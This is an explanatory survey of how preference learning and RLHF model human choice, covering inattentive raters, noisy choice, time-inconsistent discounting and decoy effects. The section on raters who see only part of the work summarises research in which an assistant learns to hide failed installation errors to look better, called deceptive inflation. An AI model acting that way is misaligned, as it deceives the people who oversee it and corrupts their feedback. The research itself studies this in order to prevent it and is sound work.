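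If she treats a patient whose risk is 12% but not one whose risk is 8%, then c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. At c = 0.1, she regards missing a heart attack as nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Now suppose a perfect test settles every case before she decides, so q is always 0 or 1. Every doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones will then make the same choices, whatever her c, so we can't learn how she weighs the two mistakes from her choices, however many we observe.

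The cases that matter are those near her threshold. Laidlaw and Russell proved that a learner can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If all levels of risk are equally common, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If such cases are a tenth as common, the learner needs 738. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

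The result also covers some doctors who don't choose optimally. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner is told this, it can calculate the risk from those two measurements alone, and the same formula applies. If it isn't told which measurements she uses, the number of decisions it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The proof for this case also requires that a small change in c wouldn't make her rule disagree much more with the rules based on other measurements than it already does. If the learner is told only that her decisions are nearly optimal, it can't determine c even with unlimited data.

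A noisy-choice learner could in principle learn c from the clear cases too, by comparing how often a doctor makes each kind of mistake. Laidlaw and Russell reply that doctors don't randomly turn away patients who are obviously having heart attacks. They are more likely to ignore a measurement or give it too much weight, and such errors show up in uncertain cases.

The main weakness is that the learner has to know q, and the doctor has to judge it correctly from the information she uses. A doctor who treats whenever the real risk is above 10% may have a c of 0.1. But she would make the same decisions if her c were 0.2 and she thought every risk was twice as large as it is. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance to check whether a doctor treats them equally. A difference could mean that she cares less about one group's heart attacks or that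 she misjudges how common they are.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In RLHF, the rater often has incomplete knowledge. An AI assistant may search the web, run programs and edit files, while the rater sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who sees a log and forms a belief about what happened. She compares two logs by how much reward she expects each one to represent, and chooses between them by the noisy-choice rule. Ordinary RLHF treats her answers as judgements of what the assistant really did, so it trains the assistant to do whatever looks best to her.

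One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. To the rater, a success is worth 6, a failure with visible errors −2, a failure with hidden errors −4 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. She can see from the log when an installation succeeds. If the log is empty, the assistant either hid a failure or never tried, and she gives a 25% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values an empty log at −1.

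| What the assistant does | Average real worth | Average worth in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 1 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide its errors. If the rater suspected a hidden error more than half the time, the assistant would look better by showing its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The assistant's policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more than the best policy does, so it looks better to her. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

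The other failure, overjustification, happens when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance that an empty log means success. An installation worth 6 then looks worth 3 to her. If the assistant prints a long report, and having to read it lowers the value to her by 1, its work is worth 5 and looks worth 5, so RLHF favours the report. In general, the assistant makes the rater underestimate it less, but gives her less of what she really wants.

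Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF with unlimited comparisons ranks a suboptimal policy above an optimal one, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the rater follows the noisy-choice rule given her beliefs. The researchers regard the second assumption as optimistic.

A learner can do better if the rater's beliefs are known and included in the choice model. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while the learner that modelled the rater's beliefs chose the best action in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't fully determined the rewards.

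### What known beliefs leave open

Even a learner with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may be unable to infer what she wants. When the rater above sees a successful installation, she can't tell whether the assistant was set to hide errors. If she thinks the two settings are equally likely, her feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 6. She would give the same feedback whether both kinds were worth 6 or a success was worth 16 with hiding switched on and −4 with it off. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would hide errors.

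More generally, changing the rewards doesn't affect the feedback if the change averages to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every log she might see. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. (As in any noisy-choice model, adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't affect the feedback either.) They give an example in which some of the rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

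Sometimes there is no ambiguity, because the rewards of separate steps have to add up consistently and no change to them meets all the conditions at once. This is true of the paper's own version of the long-report example. In such cases, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards.

In practice, nobody has a probability in mind for every sequence of events that could have produced a log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes the rater's beliefs as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present. Her rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. In an early RLHF experiment that the paper cites, raters praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what the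 raters believed would attribute their praise to grasping.

Suppose a rater judges computer programs and likes them to be neat and secure. She assumes that any long, neat program is secure, and rates such programs 5. From these ratings, the learner can infer only that neatness and security are worth 5 together. She then spots a security hole in a short, neat program and rates the program 1. The learner can now infer that neatness is worth 1 and security 4. It can correctly value a long, neat program with a hidden hole at 1, even though she would rate it 5.

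Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears. A model is guaranteed to be complete if the features of everything the AI system might do can be written as weighted sums of the features the rater believes she has seen. So the rater can be wrong about the difficult cases, as long as her beliefs about other cases vary enough. But the learner must also know the real features of the difficult cases, which means that in the example, something other than the rater has to find the hidden hole.

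Nobody has a full list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré also prove that an approximate model can be enough. It has to be complete and flexible enough to represent every combination of rewards and ratings that the true model allows. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, assuming a linear translation exists from those representations to the rater's features. The proposal is preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

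## How is limited attention modelled?

A rater who sees only a log can't know what it leaves out, but people also miss things they are shown. A rater with every line of a program on her screen may overlook a security hole because checking the whole program would take an hour. Her knowledge when she chooses therefore depends partly on how closely she decided to look.

### Paying for information

Rational inattention models what to pay attention to as a choice. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory in papers published in 1998 and 2003. The chooser starts with a belief b(s) about the state of the world. She can investigate anything as closely as she likes, but each unit of information reduces her payoff by λ. She then takes the option that looks best given what she has learned.

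Rational inattention theory measures information by how much it lowers the entropy of a person's beliefs on average. Matějka and McKay give one justification for this measure in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. If the person learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, her expected effort is proportional to the expected fall in entropy.

Suppose the shopper who walks past the discount sign values another brand of coffee at 1 more than her usual one when it is on offer and 1 less when it isn't, and it is on offer half the time. With λ = 1, the attention needed to find out for certain counts as a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and improves her purchases by only 0.5 on average. A glance that leads her to the better coffee 73% of the time counts as a loss of 0.11 and improves her purchases by 0.23. No other amount of looking gives her a larger net gain, so she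 glances and sometimes buys the worse coffee.

To see where the 73% comes from, write P(a | s) for the probability that she takes option a in state s, and P₀(a) for the average of this probability over all the states she thinks possible. An optimal chooser never pays to tell apart two situations in which she would do the same thing, so the information she gathers equals the information her choice carries about the state. She therefore maximises

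Σ b(s)·P(a | s)·{R(s, a) − λ·ln[P(a | s)/P₀(a)]}

where the sum runs over states and options. As in Ortega and Braun's derivation, she can't gain at the optimum by moving a little probability from one option to another. (Doing so also shifts P₀, but this affects every option equally and cancels out.) So R(s, a) − λ·ln[P(a | s)/P₀(a)] must be the same for every option she ever takes in that state, and rearranging gives Matějka and McKay's result:

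P(a | s) ∝ P₀(a)·exp(R(s, a)/λ)

With two options, this becomes

ln[P(A | s)/P(B | s)] = [R(s, A) − R(s, B)]/λ + ln[P₀(A)/P₀(B)]

This is the noisy-choice model with β = 1/λ and an added default term. In Ortega and Braun's model, the modeller specifies the default, but here it follows from the chooser's beliefs and the penalty on information.

In his 2003 paper, Sims gave the chooser a fixed amount of attention instead of a penalty for each unit she uses. The formula still holds within a single choice problem, but λ is now the value to her of one more unit of attention. The two versions differ when the stakes change, because a chooser with a fixed amount of attention can't use more when more depends on the choice.

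### How beliefs shift the default

The shopper's default was split evenly between the brands because the other brand was on offer half the time. The next table varies only this frequency, which she knows, and keeps λ = 1. On offer days, the true reward gap is always 1 in favour of the other brand. The last column gives the gap that a learner would infer from her purchases on those days if it used the plain noisy-choice model with β = 1.

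| How often the other brand is on offer | How often she buys it on offer days | Inferred gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.07 |
| 30% | 16% | −1.63 |
| 20% | 0% | No finite value |

When offers are rare, a glance seldom changes what she should buy, so she looks less and mostly takes her usual coffee. If the chance of an offer is below about 27%, she doesn't look at all. Her purchases then look like a firm preference for the usual brand, even though she reasons correctly and knows exactly how common offers are.

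She is more attentive when the stakes are higher. If both gaps double to 2 and the other brand is still on offer only 20% of the time, she buys it on 47% of offer days. A learner that knew her beliefs and λ could calculate the default term and subtract it.

The default drops out when the options look alike to her before she investigates, as two unlabelled jars might. Matějka and McKay prove that her choices then follow the plain noisy-choice model, whatever else she believes about the options' value. This gives the model another justification, that choices are random because some information wasn't worth gathering. But the model's exponential form depends on measuring information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs can produce, for one given prior, the choice probabilities of any model that adds a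 random error to each option's value.

Attention also makes the value of one option depend on the others. A rationally inattentive diner who knows that two names on the menu refer to the same dish treats them as one option, so adding a second name for dish A doesn't change how likely the diner is to order it. Matějka and McKay's example has a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train is always worth 1/2, and each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). Suppose λ = 0.4 and the buses' speeds have a correlation of −0.4, so that when one is slow the other tends to be fast. By their formula, the traveller uses all her attention to choose between the buses and never takes the train, although both buses are slow 15% of the time. Someone who saw her board a slow bus on such a day might conclude that she dislikes trains.

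A new option can even make an old one more popular, which can't happen in the noisy-choice model. Suppose a saver keeps her money in an account that pays 1/2 for certain. A bond would pay 1 if interest rates fall and 0 otherwise, but a fall seems so unlikely that she doesn't read the news. Then someone offers her a large bet against a fall. Now the news is worth reading, and when it points to a fall she buys the bond.

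### Can any attention cost explain the choices?

These predictions all assume one particular cost of information. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test of whether a person's apparent mistakes are consistent with any cost of information at all. The test requires data on how often she chooses each option in each state of the world, which an experimenter can record because the experimenter sets the state. For given rewards, the test has two parts.

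The first concerns the occasions when she takes each option. Suppose the other coffee is on offer half the time, and the shopper buys it on 30% of offer days and 50% of the remaining days. Only 37.5% of the days she buys it are offer days, so on the days she buys it, it is worth 0.25 less to her on average than her usual coffee. She could have bought the usual coffee on all those days without learning anything more, so the effort of attention can't explain this pattern.

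The second part compares her attention across several problems. Suppose the gap between the coffees is 1 in one shop, where she picks the better coffee 80% of the time, and 2 in another, where she picks it 60% of the time. If she swapped her levels of attention between the shops, she would gather the same information overall, but her total gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, so this pattern also fails. She passes only if no rearrangement of her attention among the problems would increase her total gain.

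If she instead picks the better option 60% of the time where the gap is 1 and 80% of the time where it is 2, she passes the test. Raising her accuracy from 60% to 80% would gain her 0.2 in the first shop, where she doesn't do it, and gains her 0.4 in the second, where she does, so the cost of the extra attention must be between 0.2 and 0.4. Caplin and Dean work out how far choices can determine information costs in general.

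A preference learner doesn't know the rewards and often doesn't know the state either. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data mix what people value with what they perceive. For example, a till receipt shows which coffee a shopper bought, but not whether there was an offer she could have missed.

If the states are recorded, a learner can also use such a test to infer rewards, by keeping every reward function under which the choices pass. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies this approach to choosers who also decide what to observe. This gives a set of reward functions instead of a single estimate, and the set can be large. For example, the shopper who failed the first part would pass if she preferred the coffee at full price, perhaps because she suspects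 that discounted coffee is stale. If all coffees were worth the same to her, she would pass whatever she bought.

### Options that go unnoticed

The rationally inattentive shopper knows the other coffee exists but lacks the details. In a consideration-set model, she may not notice it at all. She first notices some of the available options, then chooses the best of those. The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay published a well-known version of this model in 2012.

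These accounts can lead to opposite conclusions from the same purchases. Suppose the shopper buys the other brand on 16% of the days when it is on offer.

| Choice model | What her purchases on offer days reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain noisy choice, β = 1 | She prefers her usual coffee by about 1.6 |
| Rational inattention, λ = 1, offers expected 30% of the time | She prefers the other brand by 1 |
| Consideration set, usual coffee always noticed | She prefers the other brand by an unknown amount, and notices it 16% of the time |

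In the consideration-set model, if a shopper always notices her usual coffee, a single purchase of the other brand shows that she prefers it, because otherwise she would have bought her usual one. The purchase doesn't show how strong that preference is, since she chooses the better of two noticed options however close they are. If she sometimes overlooks her usual coffee, a purchase no longer shows which brand she prefers, since she may buy either brand because it is the only one she noticed.

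Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay showed how to recover some preferences without knowing what a person notices. They assume that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which of the others she notices. Suppose she buys coffee A from a shelf holding A, B and C, but buys C once the shop stops stocking B. Removing B changed her choice, so she must have noticed B when she bought A, which means she prefers A to B. A learner that assumes she sees the whole shelf can't explain the change, because A was available both times.

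Their assumption is plausible for a crowded shelf, but it can fail, for instance if removing B leaves a gap that draws her eye to C. If her choices never change when options are added or removed, the learner can't infer anything about her preferences with this method, however many purchases it observes.

Varying the discount is one way to tell the two kinds of inattention apart. If the shopper knows that offers have become more generous, rational inattention predicts that she will check more often. A consideration-set model in which she notices the sign on a fixed share of days predicts no change, provided the other brand was already the better buy.

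### Too close to call, or too hard to see

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a preprint from July, applies rational inattention to the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. For a rater comparing two responses, the log odds of choosing the first are

η + β·Δ

where Δ is how much better the first response would seem to her after careful thought. The multiplier β is her attention to this particular comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer or the first-listed response. Xing uses the formula as a simplification that rational inattention motivates, since Matějka and McKay's result describes choices within a single state of the world and not the average over everything the rater might find.

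A nearly even vote now has two explanations. If the default is zero, a gap of 0.1 with β = 1 gives the better response 52.5% of the votes, and so does a gap of 5 with β = 0.02. In the first case, the responses are about equally good. In the second, one is much better but the difference is hard to see, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. Xing points out that this is especially risky for safety, because raters may struggle to notice the flaws that matter most.

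A constant β only rescales the rewards, but a β that varies between comparisons causes problems. In Xing's main example, responses A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B and C are easy to compare because they share a layout, while A has a different one.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention (β) | Log odds for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
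| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

Here ε is a small positive number. The better response wins a majority in every pair, so counting majorities would put the three responses in the right order. But no set of scores can reproduce these log odds. If A scores ε more than B and B scores 5ε more than C, then A should score 6ε more than C, but the log odds for A over C in the votes are ε.

The Bradley–Terry fit has to compromise. When each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores match the total number of comparisons that each response wins. For small ε, a probability is close to 1/2 plus a quarter of its log odds, so matching the wins amounts to matching the sums of the log odds. With C's score fixed at 0, this gives

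2r_A − r_B = ε + ε

2r_B − r_A = −ε + 5ε

The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, which ranks B above A. A wins both its comparisons narrowly, while B loses narrowly to A and beats C easily. Xing notes that the reversal persists when ε is 0.4. A then gets 60% of the votes against B and against C, and B gets 88% against C, so B wins 64% of its votes overall and A wins 60%. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to give response B, and collecting more votes would make the scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

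The result also depends on which pairs of responses the developers ask raters to compare. If raters never compared B with C, the scores would put A, the best response, ahead of both by ε. Adding that comparison, which raters find easiest, causes the reversal.

A default can mislead the learner without causing any detectable inconsistency in the votes. Suppose β = 1 and being concise adds 1 to a response's log odds against any wordier rival. A concise response that is really 0.5 worse than a wordier one will then score 0.5 higher, and the Bradley–Terry model will fit the votes perfectly.

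### How many votes it takes

Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Xing proved that the information a vote carries about the reward gap shrinks with the square of β. To identify the better of two responses whose rewards differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 votes when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1. At β = 0, no number of votes is enough. These figures are for the easy case, in which the learner knows β and there is no default.

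This affects learners that choose their own questions. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most informative comparisons are those that split people evenly. A learner that assumes the same β throughout may therefore keep asking about pairs whose differences raters can't see, and learn almost nothing from the answers. Xing concludes that developers should be suspicious of even splits on safety questions, and that tools for helping raters are useful to the extent that they increase attention to the comparisons that matter.

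### Looking for uneven attention in real votes

Inconsistent log odds like those in the three-response example should appear in real data if attention varies enough. Xing looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

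The analysis splits the log odds into a part that some set of scores can explain and a cyclic part that no set of scores can explain. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some of this is chance, since even votes generated entirely from scores look slightly inconsistent in a finite sample. In 2,000 simulations of such votes, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached the observed level (p = 0.008).

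So the votes probably don't come from a single score per model, but this is modest evidence about attention. The data combine many prompts and voters, so if one model is better at code and another at poetry, cycles can arise even when everyone reads every answer carefully. Xing acknowledges this, and also that the analysis covers only the pairs the website selected. The result held when the minimum was 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and disappeared when sparsely compared pairs were included as well.

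The cyclic share is 31% in the three-response example, but the inconsistency in the Arena data is also small. After Xing roughly corrects for noise, the best set of scores loses only about 0.001 bits of information per vote. This is somewhat reassuring about the overall rankings of models, though averaging over prompts could hide larger distortions on particular questions. A consistent default, such as a preference for concise answers, would not add to the cyclic share.

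### What response times add

Xing studied what could be learned from how long voters hesitate, which their votes don't record. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other on every trial, whereas the true gap between options in a preference task is unknown.

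People differed greatly in how reliably they saw the same gap. The slope linking the gap to the log odds, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the gap was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the gap's size, which is little, but far more than a single choice carried.

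The experiment also tracked people's eye movements. For a given gap, each extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for a one-step increase in the gap. This resembles the default η, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

A common model in psychology, drift-diffusion, shows how a preference learner could use response times. Noisy evidence accumulates at an average speed v until it reaches a boundary at distance a on one side or the other, and the person then chooses that side. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, and we ignore the time she needs to read the options and press a button, then

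log odds = 2·a·v

mean time = (a/v)·tanh(a·v)

The first equation is the noisy-choice model again, and choices alone determine only the product of a and v. The mean decision time makes it possible to separate them. Suppose two diners both choose dish A over dish B 70% of the time, one taking a second on average and the other four. The equations give the quick diner a speed of 0.41 and a boundary of 1.03, and the slow diner a speed of 0.21 and a boundary of 2.06. If speed reflects strength of preference, the quick diner prefers A twice as strongly and is half as cautious, a difference that can't be inferred from their choices alone.

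However, speed depends on attention as well as preference. If evidence about a large difference is hard to find, it accumulates slowly, and the model predicts the same choices and response times as for a small difference that is easy to see. Response times can therefore separate a hasty choice from a weak preference more readily than a hidden difference from a small one. Xing suggests that they would also help identify hidden differences, and recommends that annotation platforms release them. The bars don't test this, because no large gap was harder to see than a small one. A better test would include pairs in which one response has a serious but well-hidden flaw, and check whether raters take longer over them than over real ties.

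### Proposals that people can check

An assistant can offer people suggestions they can judge, rather than correct for their limited attention afterwards. Zhu and colleagues designed their model for this purpose. In it, a person becomes less likely to accept a change as it gets larger and harder to check.

In Xing's notation, Zhu and colleagues represent difficulty with the default η, while Xing represents it with the multiplier β. If nobody can check a rewrite, Xing's model with no other default predicts that a person accepts it about half the time, whether it is good or bad, while Zhu and colleagues' model predicts that she almost always rejects it. Under rational inattention, she may accept or reject it, depending on her beliefs. If she expects the assistant's work to be good and checking takes a lot of effort, she accepts without looking, and her acceptance shows that she trusts the assistant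 rather than that she likes the rewrite.

Zhu and colleagues built a planner that considers two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it calculates how likely the person is to accept, what either answer would show about her preferences and her difficulty in checking, and which second proposal would then be best.

They tested it on simulated users in a corridor with four branches. The user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one and can make five proposals to get her there. It can suggest any location, but the difficulty of judging a suggestion grows with the square of its distance. The table shows how often each assistant succeeded in 200 runs when suggestions were hard to judge.

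| Assistant | Success |
|---|---|
| Suggests whatever looks most valuable, ignoring difficulty | 0% |
| Suggests locations at random | 9.5% |
| Allows for the average user's difficulty, looks one proposal ahead | 20.0% |
| Learns this user's difficulty, looks one proposal ahead | 21.5% |
| Learns this user's difficulty, looks two proposals ahead | 51.5% |
| Knows the user's preferences and difficulty from the start | 99.0% |

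The assistants that looked one step ahead kept suggesting distant locations, which users turned down. The two-step planner chose closer ones. Its advantage disappeared when checking was easier, or when the shared part of the corridor was valuable enough that simple suggestions did well.

A second task tested why looking ahead helps. The user has two possible goals, worth 5 and 4 to her. The assistant can suggest a goal straight away, but she is likely to accept it even if she prefers the other. Or it can first suggest a stop on the way to one of the goals, which is worth 1 to her if it leads to her favourite and −3 if it doesn't, so her answer reveals which goal she prefers. The planner suggested a stop first in every run and reached her favourite goal 81.5% of the time. A similar planner looked just as far ahead but didn't account for what it would learn from her first answer. It never suggested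 a stop and reached her favourite goal 55.5% of the time.

These results show that planning for limited attention can help when the assistant models it correctly. The simulated users followed the assistant's choice model exactly, and the tasks were small enough for the assistant to track every combination of preference and difficulty. Zhu and colleagues also note that distance may be a poor measure of difficulty in real work. In a program, for example, a one-line change that many other parts depend on may be harder to check than a long, self-contained one.

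## How are inconsistent choices modelled?

An inattentive chooser may pick something she doesn't want, but her preferences stay the same. A man who sets his alarm for six and turns it off when it rings is harder to model, because at night he prefers to go running and in the morning he prefers to sleep. Other people rank the same options differently depending on what else is on the menu or how the options are worded. A learner that fits the noisy-choice model to such people averages their conflicting choices and treats the conflict as random error. Most alternative models keep one stable reward and add a rule for how delay, menus or wording distort it, though a few drop the assumption of a single reward.

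### Rewards that shrink with delay

The best-known model of changes of mind over time is hyperbolic discounting, in which

value = reward / (1 + k·delay)

and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have €5 on one day or €10 three days later.

| When she decides | Value of the €5 | Value of the €10 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days before the €5 is due | 0.83 | 1.11 | €10 |
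| Two days before | 1.67 | 1.67 | Either |
| On the day | 5.00 | 2.50 | €5 |

She plans to wait for the €10 but changes her mind once the €5 is less than two days away. Reinforcement learning normally uses exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Her ranking would then never change, because each passing day would raise the value of both sums in the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) points out that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property.

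Such a person's behaviour over several steps depends on whether she expects the change. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and the benefit one step later 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her before she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

A naive chooser doesn't foresee this, so she buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated chooser foresees it and doesn't buy the membership. A resolute chooser joins and exercises, because she sticks to the plan she made at the start. All three have the same rewards and k, so a learner can't infer from someone walking past the gym that she doesn't care about being fit.

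### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and time inconsistency together. In the notation used so far, their chooser follows

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β·EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + k·d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where d is how many steps ahead she is imagining, and the average runs over the next states s′ and the actions a′ she expects to take there. When she actually acts, d is 0. The naive chooser predicts a′ with delay d + 1, as though she will rank things tomorrow the way she ranks them today. The sophisticated chooser predicts a′ with delay 0, which is how she will really choose when she gets there. If she is unsure about the world, she also averages over her beliefs and updates them with Bayes' rule.

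Five things therefore describe a person: her rewards, her beliefs, k, β, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Evans and colleagues gave each a uniform prior within a fixed range. They wrote each type of person as a short program that simulates its own later choices. They then computed the probability of each combination of values on a grid, given the steps the person took.

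Their scenarios involve a walker looking for lunch. She can go to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut shop, and each place gives her one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 3 on arrival and nothing afterwards, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 a step later. With k = 1, the places have these values:

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of branch 2 |
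|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut branch 1 | 4 | 0.60 | |
| Doughnut branch 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Café, direct route past branch 2 | 7 | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| Café, by a detour | 9 | 0.75 | |

The naive walker sets off for the café by the direct route, but goes into branch 2 for a doughnut instead. The sophisticated walker knows that she would do the same on the direct route, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to branch 1.

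The naive walk is hard to explain with a fixed ranking. Someone who preferred a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who preferred the café would have kept walking. The learner infers that the walker either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut once she was at the door.

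She may take the detour to avoid temptation, or because she wants noodles and doesn't know that the noodle shop has closed. The learner keeps both explanations and also infers how they depend on other quantities. For example, the noodle shop's value matters only if she thinks the shop is open.

In a third scenario, the learner sees three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one taking the detour to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, or higher if the prior makes very erratic choices less likely. The full model treats the undiscounted rewards as her preferences, which already assumes which of her conflicting choices should count.

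### Do people draw the same conclusions?

In experiments published in 2016, Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker usually liked the café, then rated four explanations of either the naive walk or the detour. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

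In a second experiment, people didn't see the earlier evidence or know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk in their own words, and 40 explained the detour. For each walk, the three explanations people gave most often also ranked highest in the model. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking branch 2 better, both in people's explanations and in the model. It ranked lower in the model because giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, requires rewards in a narrow range.

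Fifty people saw the three walks, and 54% of them thought that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as close to the model's 0.59, but it is weak support for the model. Their 95% interval is 7 percentage points either way, which is about one standard error for 50 people. It should be about twice as wide, so an even split is well within it. The share of people who pick an answer is also a different quantity from how confident one observer should be.

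The experiments show that people readily explain a walker's behaviour by temptation when they already know what the walker likes. But the walkers were fictional, so nobody could check whether the inferences were right. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

### What discounting leaves ambiguous

Even a learner that knows the discount rate k and has unlimited data may be unable to learn what a time-inconsistent person should do. Suppose someone is choosing between going out this evening and staying at home, which has a value of 0. With k = 1 per day, she values tomorrow's reward at half its actual worth, so two very different evenings out can look equally good to her when she decides.

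| What going out is like | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Value when she decides | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant now, good later | −4 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Pleasant now, bad later | 4 | −6 | 1 | −2 |

With β = 1, she goes out 73% of the time in both cases. An assistant that judged her interests by her undiscounted rewards should encourage her to go out in the first case and discourage her in the second, but it can't tell from her choices which case she is in.

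Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. They considered tasks of limited length in which the person's actions affect where she ends up, and noisy choosers who are naive, sophisticated or resolute. Whatever her true rewards are, other rewards predict exactly the same behaviour but imply a different best course of action under exponential discounting, unless her own discounting and the exponential kind treat the first step of delay alike. An exponential discounter's choices are similarly ambiguous, but this does no harm as long as the learner applies that person's discount rate to the rewards.

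The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment. If tomorrow's reward arrived after three days, going out would be worth −1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the learner could distinguish the two cases. Varying the delay therefore helps, provided the rewards stay the same.

### A third option that changes the ranking

How people rank options can also depend on what else is available. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) illustrates this with two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, that both include free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. When an otherwise identical London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. This is the decoy effect, or attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version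 of an option makes people more likely to choose the original.

The noisy-choice model can't produce this effect. If nobody picks the trip without coffee, a learner using this model infers a gap of 0.85/β in favour of Paris from the short list and 0.41/β from the long list.

The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it falls in the middle of the range. Some guests who would choose a €70 hotel rated 7 over a €120 hotel rated 8 may switch to the €120 hotel once a €200 hotel rated 9 appears beside them. In the similarity effect, near-duplicates take choices from each other, as the two names for dish A did.

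A person with stable preferences could show such effects if she finds it hard to judge what each option is worth, though some researchers take the effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences. In a model that Andrew Howes and colleagues published in 2016, she has two sources of information. One is a rough estimate of each option's total worth, equal to the true value plus a random error. The other is a set of comparisons on single attributes, such as which hotel is cheaper, and she gets some of these comparisons wrong. She combines the two sources using Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected worth.

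A decoy matters here because beating another option is evidence of quality. Suppose she knows only that each trip's worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so she expects 0.5 from each. If she learns that London with coffee beats some third trip, her estimate for London rises to 2/3, while Paris stays at 0.5. This reasoning is sound if the third trip is there by chance, but it misleads her if a travel agent added that trip to make London look good.

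### Inferring utility through the comparisons

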